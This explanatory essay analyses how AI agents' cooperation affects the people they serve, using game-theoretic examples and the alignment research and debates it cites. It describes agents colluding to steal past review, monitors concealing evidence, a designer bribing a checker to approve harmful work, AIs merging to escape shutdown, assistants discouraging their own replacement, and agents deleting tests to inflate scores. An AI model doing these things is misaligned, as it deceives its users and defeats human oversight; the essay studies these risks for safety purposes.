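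| | Second car takes the autobahn | Second car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If one took the beach road instead, it would get 2 and the other would get 6. The car on the beach road would be worse off on that trip, but if the cars took turns, each would average 4 over time. If the passengers' payoffs are the same as their cars', each passenger loses an average of 1 per trip because the cars do not take turns.

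Individual alignment is the match between one agent and its principal, on the scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, Sourbut and colleagues first put both sets of payoffs into a standard form. In their experiments, they subtract the average payoff over all outcomes and divide by the overall size of what remains, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. Alignment is then

1 − ½ × (the distance between the two standardised sets of payoffs).

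The distance runs from 0 for identical preferences to 2 for opposite ones. If the first passenger got 6 for the beach road and 2 for the autobahn, with the same congestion costs, the alignment between passenger and car would be about 0.16.

Individual capability measures how well an agent responds to what the others do. It is 1 if the agent always makes its best reply and 0 if it makes its worst. In the example, a car that always takes the autobahn has an individual capability of 1, even though the two cars together do badly.

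Collective alignment measures how much the agents agree. Sourbut and colleagues compare each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the agents' average payoff, and they give more weight to agents with stronger preferences. The value is 1 if all the agents want the same thing. For the two cars it is about 0.35, because both dislike congestion but each wants the autobahn to itself. This conflict limits what cooperation can achieve. Each car would get 6 if it had the autobahn to itself, but they can't both have that, so the best possible average is 4.

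Collective capability measures how much of the available gain from cooperation the agents obtain. For agents that always make their best reply, the starting point is the worst equilibrium. In this example, the worst equilibrium gives an average of 3 and the best possible average is 4, so cars that always crowd onto the autobahn have a collective capability of 0 and cars that take turns have a capability of 1. An average of 3.5 would give a capability of 0.5. The result is the same whether the agents reach a given average by communicating, making commitments or following a rule of the road.

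### Perfect control with an almost total loss

Sourbut and colleagues' first important result, Lemma 2, shows that when two agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and always make their best reply, the game between them can have a single equilibrium, in which the principals lose nearly everything they could have had.

Changing the payoffs of the open and guarded assistants shows how. If both are open, each gets 99. If both are guarded, each gets 1. If only one is guarded, it gets 100 and the open one gets 0. Whatever the other assistant does, being guarded is better by 1, so both are guarded and each user gets 1 instead of 99, a loss of 98% on a scale from 0 to 100. With payoffs of 999 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the loss would be 99.8%, and larger scales can bring it as close to 100% as one likes.

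Lemma 4 shows that the agents can also agree with each other almost completely and still lose almost everything, so the loss doesn't require a serious conflict between the users. The service-quality game is an example. With qualities from 0 to 7, the agents lose 7 points out of a range of 10. As the quality scale gets longer, their preferences become nearly identical and their loss approaches the whole range.

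Even agents with identical preferences can fail to coordinate if there is more than one good outcome. If Ana and Ben would be equally happy to meet at either of two cafés, their assistants still have to pick the same one.

### Efficient but not necessarily the best

When agents are perfectly capable and perfectly aligned, Proposition 3 guarantees an efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome would make one principal better off without making another worse off. The principals are guaranteed the highest average payoff only if the agents also weigh the principals' gains correctly.

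For example, suppose the assistants can choose between two deals. The first is worth 10 to Ana and 4 to Ben, and the second is worth 6 to each, so the first has the higher average, 7 against 6. Ana's assistant has the same payoffs as Ana, but Ben's assistant has payoffs three times as large as Ben's. Ben's assistant is still perfectly aligned with him, because multiplying all of its payoffs by three doesn't change which deals it prefers. The assistants' payoffs are 10 and 12 for the first deal, a total of 22, and 6 and 18 for the second, a total of 24. If they choose by total payoff, they take the second deal. Neither person could do better without the other doing worse, but their average payoff is 6 when it could have been 7.

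The weights are correct if each person's gains count as much between the agents as they do between the principals. The unequal bargains in Project Deal suggest that a stronger negotiator can have much the same effect as a larger weight. Correct weights also require someone to decide how Ana's gains compare with Ben's. Perfect alignment with each person separately does not settle this, because each person's preferences concern only how good the outcomes are for that person.

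### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 combines these problems into one limit on how much the principals can lose. In simplified notation, it is

*L* ≤ *A* + *r* × [*M* + (1 − *C*) × *G*] + *R*.

*L* is the principals' loss, the difference between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get.

*A* is the part due to misalignment. It weights each agent's distance from perfect alignment by the strength of its principal's preferences, and a constant converts the result into a limit on lost payoff. If every agent is faithful, *A* is 0.

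*M* measures how much worse the worst equilibrium can get when individual agents make mistakes and do not always choose their best replies. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, fully rational agents get everything they could want, but agents that are slightly less than rational can end up with almost nothing. In many other games, small mistakes do much less harm.

*G* is the gain available from cooperation, the difference between the agents' best possible average and their average in the worst equilibrium. *C* is their collective capability, so (1 − *C*) × *G* is the part of that gain they fail to obtain.

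The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. If the conversion rate differs between agent-principal pairs, *r* lies between the lowest and highest rates, and *R* corrects for the difference. *R* can be 0 if all the rates are equal, which is the condition on weights in Proposition 3, or if the agents all have the same preferences.

For the two cars with faithful preferences, *A*, *M* and *R* are all 0, *r* is 1 and *G* is 4 − 3 = 1. If the cars do not cooperate at all, *C* is 0 and the theorem limits the passengers' loss to 1, and they lose exactly that much. If the cars take turns, *C* is 1 and the passengers lose nothing.

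The theorem shows that the principals are guaranteed the best average payoff available to them if their agents are faithful, make no mistakes, obtain all the gains from cooperation and give the principals the right weights. If the principals' wishes conflict, even the best outcome may give each of them much less than they want. Sourbut and colleagues describe solving all the problems they study as generally necessary as well as sufficient. It is necessary for a guarantee, but people can still get a good result by luck. For example, if one passenger preferred the beach road and the other the autobahn, two faithful cars would need no skill at cooperating.

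More cooperation doesn't always help. Raising *C* lowers the limit on the loss, but if *A* is large, the loss can still rise while staying below that limit. This happened when the assistants agreed to hide their mistake about the time zone.

The theorem doesn't refute Kosoy either. It takes the agents' collective capability as given and doesn't explain where it comes from. If faithful agents can design good ways to cooperate, *C* will rise without anyone else having to work on it. But in the model, faithful agents can have any level of collective capability, so someone who expects faithfulness and high collective capability to arrive together needs a reason, such as Kosoy's argument that agents gain by becoming cooperative.

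### Simulations

Sourbut and colleagues tested how principals fare in randomly generated games, changing one of the four measures at a time and holding the others at 0.9. For each value, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each, found the outcomes that agents with those levels of capability might reach, and recorded the principals' average payoff.

The principals did better as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games, which the researchers explain by how easy it is to coordinate when there are so few outcomes. Low collective alignment also limited how well the principals could do, even when everything else was favourable. This gives some support for working on alignment first, but only for very small games. An economy of trading agents has far more possible outcomes, so coordination may be a larger part of the problem there.

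The researchers also tried games with up to 1,000 outcomes and fixed the other measures at values from 0 to 1. They report that the overall pattern held, although the theorem's limit was further from the actual losses in larger games and when the fixed measures were lower. The pattern can't hold in every case, since agents whose preferences oppose their principals' would normally do more harm by cooperating better. In the main experiment, the researchers kept individual alignment at 0.9 when varying collective capability, so the results apply most directly to agents that are already close to faithful.

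A second experiment tested how well the four measures could be estimated from a limited number of observations, using 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. An observer can measure alignment by comparing the agent's and the principal's payoffs for the outcomes that occur, but measuring capability also requires knowing what better or worse agents would have achieved, which the observer may never see. Nor can an observer reliably infer how well an agent will act with others from watching it act alone, or how well a group's members would do alone from watching the group. A company that tests its assistant only with one user at a time could therefore find it faithful and competent, and still not know how well it will work with another company's assistant.

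## The case that cooperative skill is dangerous in misaligned agents

When agents want something that people do not, their failure to cooperate protects people. For example, two assistants that cannot rely on each other will struggle to hide a mistake. Training agents to cooperate better removes this protection, because it also helps any misaligned agents work together.

### Agents that want the opposite

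In the extreme case, each agent's payoff is the negative of its principal's. If an outcome gives the agents 5 and 3, their principals get −5 and −3. For any number of agents,

principals' welfare = −(agents' average payoff).

Each one-point increase in the agents' average welfare lowers the principals' welfare by one point, so any cooperation that benefits the agents makes people worse off.

An agent's gain equals its principal's loss only if their payoffs use the same units. Even with different units, a deal that every agent prefers to no deal leaves every principal worse off. The proof is the same as for faithful agents, except that the payoff equation has a minus sign: *v* = −*a* × *u* + *c*, where *a* is positive.

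Suppose the passengers in the two self-driving cars have preferences exactly opposite to their cars'. The passengers' best outcome is for both cars to crowd onto the beach road, which gives each passenger 0. If the cars don't cooperate, they both take the autobahn and get 3 each, so each passenger gets −3. If the cars take turns, they average 4 and their passengers average −4.

| | Cars do not cooperate | Cars take turns |
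|---|---|---|
| Passengers' average payoff | −3 | −4 |
| Passengers' loss, compared with their best outcome | 3 | 4 |
| Limit on the loss from Theorem 1 | 16 | 15 |

The last row shows the limit that Sourbut and colleagues' theorem puts on the loss. The misalignment term *A* is 15, using the standardisation from their experiments and the smallest constant the theorem allows. The remaining 1 in the limit is the gain that the cars miss by not cooperating, so the limit falls when they take turns, even though the actual loss rises.

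The theorem remains true, since 4 is less than 15, but it is no longer useful. These passengers can lose at most 4 on average, so a limit of 15 rules nothing out. The same problem arises in every game where agents and principals are completely opposed, because it follows from the definitions that the misalignment term alone is then at least twice the difference between the principals' best and worst possible average payoffs.

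An agent's goals are unlikely to be the exact opposite of its principal's by accident. To find the worst possible hour in Ana's calendar, an assistant that wanted the opposite of what she wants would need to understand her wishes as well as a faithful assistant does.

### Agents that do not care either way

A likelier danger is an agent whose goals have nothing to do with people's interests. On Sourbut and colleagues' scale, with the same standardisation, an agent whose payoffs are uncorrelated with its principal's has an alignment of about 0.29. Large changes made by such agents would hurt people more often than help them, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. The agents would also use land, energy and money that people need.

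In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano described an AI that wants a lot of paperclips, a stock example of a goal people don't share. If humanity wants human flourishing, the future becomes a compromise between the two goals. Christiano warned that if AI systems are much more competent than people, the compromise might be almost entirely paperclips.

The harm can also be a side effect that no agent wants. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) gives the example of waste heat. The heat that running AIs produce matters little today, but a large enough population of them could warm the Earth enough to restrict biological life. This could happen even if the AIs traded peacefully with one another and kept all their agreements.

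Bayesian Investor also compares people's position with that of cats. Cats are good at getting people to feed them, pet them and often pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to spay cats. Vets make it easy, and owners put social pressure on one another. Most of these people mean cats no harm, yet cats can't influence the practice because they can't take part in the discussion.

### What joint action adds

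One misaligned agent can do damage, but a group can divide the work. A company might let one agent order goods, another approve invoices and a third make payments, so that none of them can steal alone. This safeguard fails if all three cooperate to steal. The agents can also combine what they know. If one knows when a manager reviews payments and another knows which amounts are too small to attract attention, together they can choose a theft that the manager will probably miss.

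Members of a group may accept losses for its sake. Investigators often break up human conspiracies by offering leniency to the first member who talks, which works because members care what happens to them personally. An agent that cares only about a shared goal that nobody assigned has no use for leniency if the others can achieve the goal without that agent. It might take the blame and let people shut it down. This still counts as cooperation because the agent prefers a world where the group succeeds. Assistants that care only about their own ratings would be much easier to turn against each other.

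AI Safety Book's *Cooperation*, part of an online textbook, describes how competition between groups can lead agents to cooperate within their own group, and warns that AI systems might come to favour other AIs over people. AIs that trade favours could develop a similar bias, because people may take much longer than other AIs to return one.

Cooperation can also silence agents that would otherwise have warned people. Suppose 20 agents know about the theft and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they decide as a group, with the same 10% chance of reporting, it is 90%. A single faithful agent that knows about the theft could still expose it, if people believed the warning. People who rely on agents to watch one another therefore need some of them to stay outside any agreement.

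### Whether AIs could merge their goals

The danger would be greater if AIs could cooperate much more easily than people do. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared the options of two AIs that want to cooperate to those of two companies that do. The companies can trade, but they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company works in its owners' interests. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies.

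In 2019 Dai argued more broadly that AIs would probably be able to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people, with merging as one possible method. He was replying in part to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared people's future among much more capable robots to retirement in a foreign country. Retired people have few skills to offer, but they can live well if the local law protects their property. Hanson hoped robots would keep the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on a shared law to protect them.

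Dai also saw a conflict between cooperation and human control. If people can shut down one AI but not another, the two can't easily merge, because people would either be able to shut down the merged system or not. If merging gives AIs a large competitive advantage, a developer who keeps the off switch gives up some of that advantage. Developers trying to make their agents better at cooperating could then be under pressure to make them harder to control.

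An example from the discussion of Dai's argument shows why merging would be valuable. Suppose one country has a 90% chance of conquering another, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. Both would do better to settle the matter by rolling a ten-sided die. But if the stronger country loses the roll, it can start the war anyway. That raises the weaker country's overall chance of defeat from 90% to 99%, so it has no reason to agree. Two AIs might avoid this problem by agreeing on the design of a joint successor, building it where both could watch, gradually moving their resources to it and then shutting themselves down.

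Critics have raised several practical objections to the idea of AIs merging their goals. An AI's goals may be too mixed up with the rest of its neural network to be separated and combined with another's. A program that breaks an agreement is harder to catch than a person because it can copy itself elsewhere and hide. AIs may also have a wider range of goals than people, which would make it harder for them to predict one another. Even if two AIs could combine their goals, the merged system might ignore whichever goal was harder to achieve. Bayesian Investor adds that an AI might lie about what code it is running, and expects merging to take longer and work less neatly than its supporters imagine. In the meantime, people might keep enough bargaining power to get some of their values included.

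Merging also requires the AIs to build a successor that reliably has the goals they agreed on. People do not yet know how to build an AI that reliably has the goals they choose. If this remains difficult for AIs too, two of them could merge and both end up worse off because their successor has different goals.

Dai's more general argument, which does not depend on merging, is that developers can try many more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some will be much better at coordinating than people, and that competition will favour them. Competition can also favour agents that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, so Dai has in mind cooperation with some way of making sure that both sides contribute. This argument seems stronger than the one about merging, because agents can do a lot of harm together with ordinary messages and promises.

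### Agreements that people could not join

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about advanced AI, expects superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person) to leave people out of their agreements. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a world with 20 superintelligences that all have different goals. The natural result, he writes, is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

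His reason is that people cannot reliably analyze the code of a superintelligence. The two charitable funds could cooperate because each could read the other's program, but a person reading a superintelligence's code could not tell a real commitment from a false one. People also have no code to show in return.

Yudkowsky uses a similar argument against plans to make AIs check each other's work. Suppose people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any agent that lets a harmful design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve the design, even though the two have never negotiated. Or the designer could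 hide the code for a new superintelligence in the design, and write that code so the checker can see it will divide the universe between them. Yudkowsky says the first kind of commitment is beyond AIs of human-level intelligence, so this argument does not apply to every pair of agents people might use today.

A reader's comment on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares people to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two industrial powers off against each other. The two powers turn out to understand each other better than the leader understands either of them.

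But if even one of the 20 superintelligences were faithful to people, it could read the others' code and make commitments on people's behalf. How much it obtained would depend on what it could offer or withhold, but people would be represented in the agreement. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends both on how well superintelligences can coordinate and on nobody having built a faithful one.

Christiano gives a different reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that developers can use training to select systems that are good at finding flaws in other systems' proposals, so they need not rely on the checker wanting to expose the designer. Yudkowsky would have to show both that the systems would cooperate and that this training would fail to produce a working check. Hanson, in a passage quoted in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, calls it implausible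 that all advanced AIs would naturally merge to defeat checks based on competition.

Bayesian Investor discusses practical measures from the researcher Eric Drexler for making collusion harder. Developers can ask several different systems for proposals and several others for criticism, so any one critic can expose a bad plan. They can reward critics for finding faults, give each system only the information its task requires, and start it afresh each time so it remembers no earlier deals. Yudkowsky's designer would then need to win over every critic, and each would know little about what it stood to gain. Bayesian Investor thinks these measures are affordable but doubts that a typical developer would bother with them. It estimates a 50% chance that they would give people enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

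### What the danger depends on

Cooperative skill adds much danger only if there are many misaligned agents. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that AI systems are very numerous and think very quickly. He also agrees with an audience member that people would have a better chance of understanding the systems if they deployed fewer of them and put more work into each deployment. But numbers matter less if a single misaligned system could do the worst damage alone, so cooperative skill adds most to the danger when misaligned agents are common and none could achieve much by itself.

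The agents also need compatible goals, though not identical ones. The designer and the checker want different things but could still agree to divide the universe. Real systems' goals might not be compatible, or they might combine in a way that makes cooperation helpful. Bayesian Investor imagines a huge number of AIs with roughly human values, each with its own random errors. If the errors were unrelated and the AIs had equal bargaining power, the errors would cancel out and the AIs would agree on what people want. But Bayesian Investor thinks it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly unrelated errors, and AIs trained in similar ways may well share errors. Researchers can test this part of the argument by looking for shared goals and errors in existing models.

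Finally, misaligned agents have to find one another without alerting anyone else. If 10% of agents are misaligned and one of them approaches others at random, each approach has a 90% chance of reaching an agent that might report it. If there are many agents to choose from, the chance that its first three approaches all reach misaligned agents is 0.1%. Misaligned agents would do much better if they could recognise likely partners, or if other agents also tended to go along with a group. A group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attack provides evidence about how agents make contact and recruit others.

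## What happens when agents are only partly aligned

Many real agents are probably neither fully faithful nor wholly misaligned. One agent may care mostly about its principal but a little about something else in every decision. Another may be faithful on every matter but one. A third may pursue the score people use to judge its work instead of what they meant the score to measure. A group can also be partly aligned because some members are faithful and others are not.

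### Two systems that care mostly about people

A commenter on an AI safety forum imagined two advanced systems that are each close to aligned, giving a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. Their training has taught them to play Nash equilibria when they meet other powerful systems. The only equilibrium between these two is to compete ruthlessly for resources, which makes the Earth uninhabitable.

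The commenter doubted the example, because a system might instead choose whatever it predicts people would approve of on careful reflection. Such a system wouldn't compete ruthlessly, because people wouldn't approve. Its bargaining would also improve with its general ability, so a very powerful system would be unlikely to bargain badly. The commenter also suspected that systems this bad at bargaining would be bad at acquiring resources. They might attack each other early on and end up crippled, or one might win. The commenter thought people would be all right if one won, since it would still be mostly aligned.

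The example has no payoffs, so it doesn't show what would happen if the two systems learned to cooperate. The two games below are illustrations with invented numbers, not estimates of how real systems behave. In both, each agent's payoff is

0.9 × human value + 0.1 × the agent's own control of resources.

Human value means how well things go for people. Both agents care about the same people, so they disagree only about who controls the resources.

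### When the agents' side goals conflict

In the first game, human value starts at 10. Each agent can hold, which changes nothing, or grab resources. A grab lowers human value by 1, gives the grabber 10 units of control and takes 10 from the other agent.

If both hold, each gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. If only one grabs, human value falls to 9. The grabber then gets 8.1 + 1 = 9.1 and the other gets 8.1 − 1 = 7.1. If both grab, human value falls to 8, their gains and losses of control cancel out, and each gets 7.2.

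| | Second agent holds | Second agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent holds** | 9, 9 (human value 10) | 7.1, 9.1 (human value 9) |
| **First agent grabs** | 9.1, 7.1 (human value 9) | 7.2, 7.2 (human value 8) |

Grabbing raises an agent's payoff by 0.1 whatever the other agent does, because it gains 1 from the extra control and loses only 0.9 from the harm to people. Both therefore grab, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's game, where nearly aligned agents undercut each other until the service is worthless. If the agents can make a binding agreement to hold, each gets 9 instead of 7.2, and human value stays at 10 instead of falling to 8.

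Cooperation would help people here even if the agents cared much less about them. One agent's gain in control is always the other's loss, so the two payoffs add up to 1.8 × human value. An agreement that leaves both agents better off must raise this total, so it must raise human value. The same would be true if each agent gave people a weight of only 0.01, because the total would then be 0.02 × human value.

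This result holds only if the agents can take control from each other and from no one else. If two companies' agents stop taking money from each other's budgets, they might start looking for resources elsewhere, and most of those belong to people.

### When the agents' side goals agree

In the second game, the agents can work together to gain control in a way that harms people. If both join a project, each gains 100 units of control and human value falls from 10 to 2. If only one joins, the project fails, neither agent gains control, and human value falls by 1.

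If both hold, each gets 9, as before. If only one makes the attempt, human value is 9 and each agent gets 8.1. If both join, each gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8.

| | Second agent holds | Second agent joins |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent holds** | 9, 9 (human value 10) | 8.1, 8.1 (human value 9) |
| **First agent joins** | 8.1, 8.1 (human value 9) | 11.8, 11.8 (human value 2) |

In one equilibrium of this game, both agents hold, because an agent's payoff would drop from 9 to 8.1 if it made an attempt alone. In another equilibrium, which the agents prefer, both join. Human value stays at 10 if they can't coordinate and both hold, but falls to 2 if they cooperate.

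The agents need little trust in each other to do this. An agent that joins gains 3.7 if the other joins too and loses 0.9 if it doesn't, so joining is worthwhile if the other seems at least about 20% likely to join. Once they agree, neither gains by backing out. In the first game, however, an agent would gain 0.1 by breaking the agreement, so the agents would need a way to make it binding. If a developer let these agents talk but not make binding commitments, the agents would therefore cooperate when it is harmful but not when it is helpful.

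People could change the second game by rewarding an agent for reporting the other's attempt. An agent that expects the other to join gets 8.1 by holding and 11.8 by joining. A reward of more than 37 units of control would outweigh this difference and make holding the better choice whatever the other agent did. If both agents knew about the reward, neither would make an attempt, and people would never have to give it. But people would need to be able to tell true reports from false ones, and agents that could bind themselves not to report could still make the attempt.

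### How much alignment is enough

Suppose an agent gives a weight of *w* to human value and 1 − *w* to control, and the joint project offers it a prize of *V* units of control. It gets 10*w* if it refuses and 2*w* + (1 − *w*)*V* if both agents join. It therefore refuses if 8*w* is greater than (1 − *w*)*V*, which means

*w* > *V* / (*V* + 8).

| Prize (units of control) | Weight on human value needed to refuse |
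|---|---|
| 10 | 0.556 |
| 72 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.926 |
| 1,000 | 0.992 |
| 10,000 | 0.9992 |

The agents in the example have a weight of 0.9, just short of the 0.926 needed to refuse a prize of 100. They would refuse any prize below 72. An agent with a weight of 0.99 would refuse any prize below 792, and one with 0.999 would refuse any below 7,992. Each time the weight on control is cut tenfold, the agent can refuse a prize about ten times as large, but the weight needed approaches 1 as the prize grows.

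The threshold is the same for a single agent that could complete the project alone. The possibility that a fight might leave one mostly aligned system in charge is therefore less reassuring, because a system with a weight of 0.9 and no rivals would still harm people for a large enough prize.

The threshold approaches 1 because the prize grows while the harm to people stays at 8. For a prize *V* and a harm *L*, the threshold is *V*/(*V* + *L*), so it would stay constant if the harm grew in proportion to the prize. An agent might also want only a limited amount of control. If it had no use for more than 50 units and the harm stayed at 8, the threshold could never exceed 50/58, or about 0.86, and an agent with a weight of 0.9 would refuse every version of the project. An agent with a side goal that is easy to satisfy may therefore be safer than one that gives less weight to a goal it can never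 satisfy.

The weight is also a poor guide to how aligned an agent will look in a particular situation. On Sourbut and colleagues' scale, with the standardisation from their experiments, each agent's alignment with people is about 0.59 in the first game and 0.02 in the second, which is close to complete opposition. Each agent has the same weights in both games, but in the second its favourite outcome is the worst one for people. Someone who tested an agent only in situations like the first game could be badly wrong about what it would do in the second.

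Agents with slightly better alignment can be worse candidates for training in cooperation. If both agents have a weight of 0.92, an agent that grabs in the first game gains control worth 0.8 to it but does harm that it counts as a loss of 0.92, so both agents hold without any agreement. In the second game, each still gets 9.84 from joining and only 9.2 from holding. The ability to cooperate therefore doesn't help people in the first game and leaves them 8 worse off in the second.

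### When nobody knows which game the agents will play

A developer deciding whether to make agents better at cooperating may not know which of these situations they will face. Suppose the agents have a weight of 0.9 and the chance that they will play the first game is *p*. Cooperation raises human value by 2 in the first game and lowers it by 8 in the second, so the expected change is

2*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 8.

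Cooperation benefits people on average only if the first game is more than 80% likely. They lose an average of 3 if the two games are equally likely and gain an average of 1 if the first game is 90% likely.

The 80% figure depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss. If people lost only 1 from the joint project, cooperation would be worthwhile whenever the first game was more than one-third likely. But if the project could permanently disempower people, the developer would need to be almost certain that the agents would never get the chance to try it.

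Agents that work for years may play both games many times. A thousand small agreements not to fight over resources could help people far more than a single harmful project would hurt them. This is a good argument for cooperation if people can recover from the project. If they can't, an early project could also deprive them of the benefits of later agreements.

### Agents that are faithful except on one matter

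Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants are faithful on everything except whether their users should replace them. When they arrange a meeting or divide a bill, the proof for faithful agents still applies. But when Ana asks whether she should switch to a newer assistant, her current one tells her not to. Ben's assistant may support this advice if it expects the same favour in return.

The harm is limited to decisions that affect the exception, but there may be many of them. An assistant that wants to avoid replacement has a reason to influence which product reviews Ana reads and which of its mistakes she hears about. It might also discourage her from asking a friend who has already switched to another assistant. Each of these decisions could look harmless to someone who didn't know the assistant was trying to avoid being replaced.

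Agents with different exceptions can also trade favours. Suppose Ana's assistant is faithful except that it promotes its developer's products, and Ben's is faithful except that it hides its own mistakes. Ben's assistant makes a mistake that wastes an hour of Ana's time. It could offer to persuade Ben to buy one of those products if Ana's assistant doesn't tell her about the mistake. Each assistant gains from the trade if it cares more about its own exception than about the small harm to its user. Without the trade, Ana would have heard about the mistake and Ben would have received honest advice about the product.

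Testing can easily miss an exception like this. If it affects one decision in 100, a test of 50 randomly chosen decisions has about a 60% chance of including none of the affected ones. Even a test on the right subject may miss the trade if it examines each assistant alone, because Ben's assistant has no reason to recommend the product until another agent offers it something.

### Agents that are faithful to the score

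People often judge an AI agent's work by a score, and the agent may learn to pursue the score itself. Suppose a company wants software that works. One agent writes the software, another reviews it, and the company scores both by how many automated tests it passes. If the agents can pass the tests only by writing good code, their cooperation helps the company. The reviewer explains what is wrong, the writer fixes it, and both scores rise.

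But the reviewer may be able to approve changes to the tests. The writer can then propose removing the difficult tests, and if the reviewer approves, they get a perfect score for broken software. It may therefore be easy for two agents to inflate a score that neither could inflate alone. Researchers have evidence of agents pursuing scores in real systems, including in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

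Agents like these can be very useful and still give no weight to what the company wants. As long as the score and the company's wishes agree, the agents behave as if they were faithful, and better cooperation improves their work. The danger comes when their joint abilities make cheating easier than doing the job. Good results from cooperation before then don't show that more cooperation will keep helping.

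The company could instead score each agent against the other. This would give the agents conflicting goals, as in the first game, and make it harder for them to agree to cheat, but it would also give each a reason to spoil the other's work. If both disliked some part of the job, or could finish sooner by doing it badly, they would still share a goal and could agree not to try very hard.

### Mixed groups of faithful and misaligned agents

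Adding a faithful agent to a group doesn't protect everyone the group affects. Suppose Ben's lamp is worth $20 to him and $14 to Ana, and Ben's assistant cares only about how many deals it closes. It offers the lamp for $5. Ana's faithful assistant accepts, because Ana gains $9. Ben loses $15, so together they end up $6 worse off. Unless Ana cares about Ben's losses, her assistant has no reason to refuse.

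A faithful agent can sometimes influence a partly aligned one if it can make commitments. In the first game, a faithful agent would give no weight to control, so it would not grab for its own benefit. The partly aligned agent could then grab without reprisal, getting 9.1 and leaving human value at 9. But suppose the faithful agent can commit to grabbing if and only if the other does. The partly aligned agent then gets 7.2 by grabbing and 9 by holding, so it holds and human value stays at 10. This isn't strictly cooperation, because the partly aligned agent would have preferred to keep its 9.1, but it uses the ability to commit, which cooperation also requires. The commitment is risky because human value would fall to 8 if the faithful agent had to carry out its threat.

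In the second game, one faithful agent can stop the project by refusing to join, because the project needs both agents. If it needed only two agents out of ten, eight faithful agents could not stop the other two just by refusing. They would have to notice the project and warn people or interfere with it.

Partly aligned agents may also accept a bribe to let a misaligned agent into their group. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, analysed this problem in a model based on the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh. The bank lent to villagers in groups of about five, and if one borrower failed to repay, the whole group could lose access to credit. The borrowers knew one another much better than the bank knew them, so they could choose reliable partners and put pressure on anyone who fell behind. Varian reports that the bank recovered 98% of its loans, compared with about 30% to 40%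 for conventional lenders in the country.

In a simple version of the model, the bank interviews one random member of a group. It lends to everyone if that person is reliable and to no one otherwise. Suppose each of four reliable borrowers can turn a loan of 1 into 1.5, for a profit of 0.5. A fifth person, who will repay nothing, offers to split his loan among them if they let him join. Each would receive an extra 0.25, but there is a one-in-five chance that the bank will interview him and refuse them all. Their expected profit rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so they accept.

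If a loan of 1 produced 3 instead, the reliable borrowers would refuse the bribe, because they would make 2 each without the unreliable borrower and an average of only 1.8 with him. Varian shows that in this model they refuse only if a loan more than doubles their money. The bank can do better by lending to one member at a time and stopping if somebody fails to repay. Each partner then has an even chance of coming after the unreliable borrower and getting only the bribe. With loans that produce 1.5, the average profit from accepting him falls to 0.4, and the others turn him down.

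People could give AI agents a similar reason to choose their partners carefully by making each agent's access to future work depend on its group's record. For this to work, the agents would need more to lose than a misaligned partner could offer them. A faithful agent would refuse any bribe that hurt its principal, so this arrangement matters most when even the better agents are only partly aligned.

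### Side deals between employees

Employees are often partly aligned with their employers because of how they are paid. A worker may care nothing about the company's profits and still work hard for a bonus. An AI could be partly aligned in the same way. Even one that cared only about paperclips might do useful work for wages if it could spend them on paperclips and had no better way to get paperclips.

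Economists have studied whether such workers' cooperation with one another helps or hurts their employer. In this research, a "side contract" is an agreement that workers make among themselves, outside their contracts with the employer. *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh, 1991) compares models that give opposite answers.

#### Deals that hide information

In 1986, Jean Tirole analysed an organisation with an employer, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows how productive he is, but the employer does not. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of the worker's productivity and is supposed to report it. The worker may prefer that the employer never sees it, so he and the supervisor have a reason to make a deal.

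For example, suppose a job costs the worker $60 to do, but the employer pays him $100 because she thinks it may cost him that much. The supervisor finds proof of the true cost. The worker would pay up to $40 to keep it secret, so the employer has to offer the supervisor at least $40 to report it. That uses up everything she would save, unless the supervisor accepts a lower salary in exchange for the chance of a reward.

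Tirole's employer can design contracts that remove the incentive to hide evidence, but she is still worse off than if deals were impossible. She might stop relying on the supervisor's reports and use fixed rules, giving up the information the supervisor could have provided.

This model resembles one AI system monitoring another and reporting to people. The two systems may have no money to exchange, but they can exchange favours. Members of extended families and other close groups often protect one another out of habit, and an AI monitor may have a similar habit that leads it to conceal evidence without a bribe. If the monitor and the system it watches share a goal that nobody assigned, the monitor also has its own reason to stay silent.

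#### Deals that enforce effort

Side deals can also help the employer. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, studied two workers who do separate jobs and can each see how hard the other is working. The employer sees only what each produces, which depends partly on luck. Both workers dislike risk, so she has to pay them extra if their pay depends heavily on luck.

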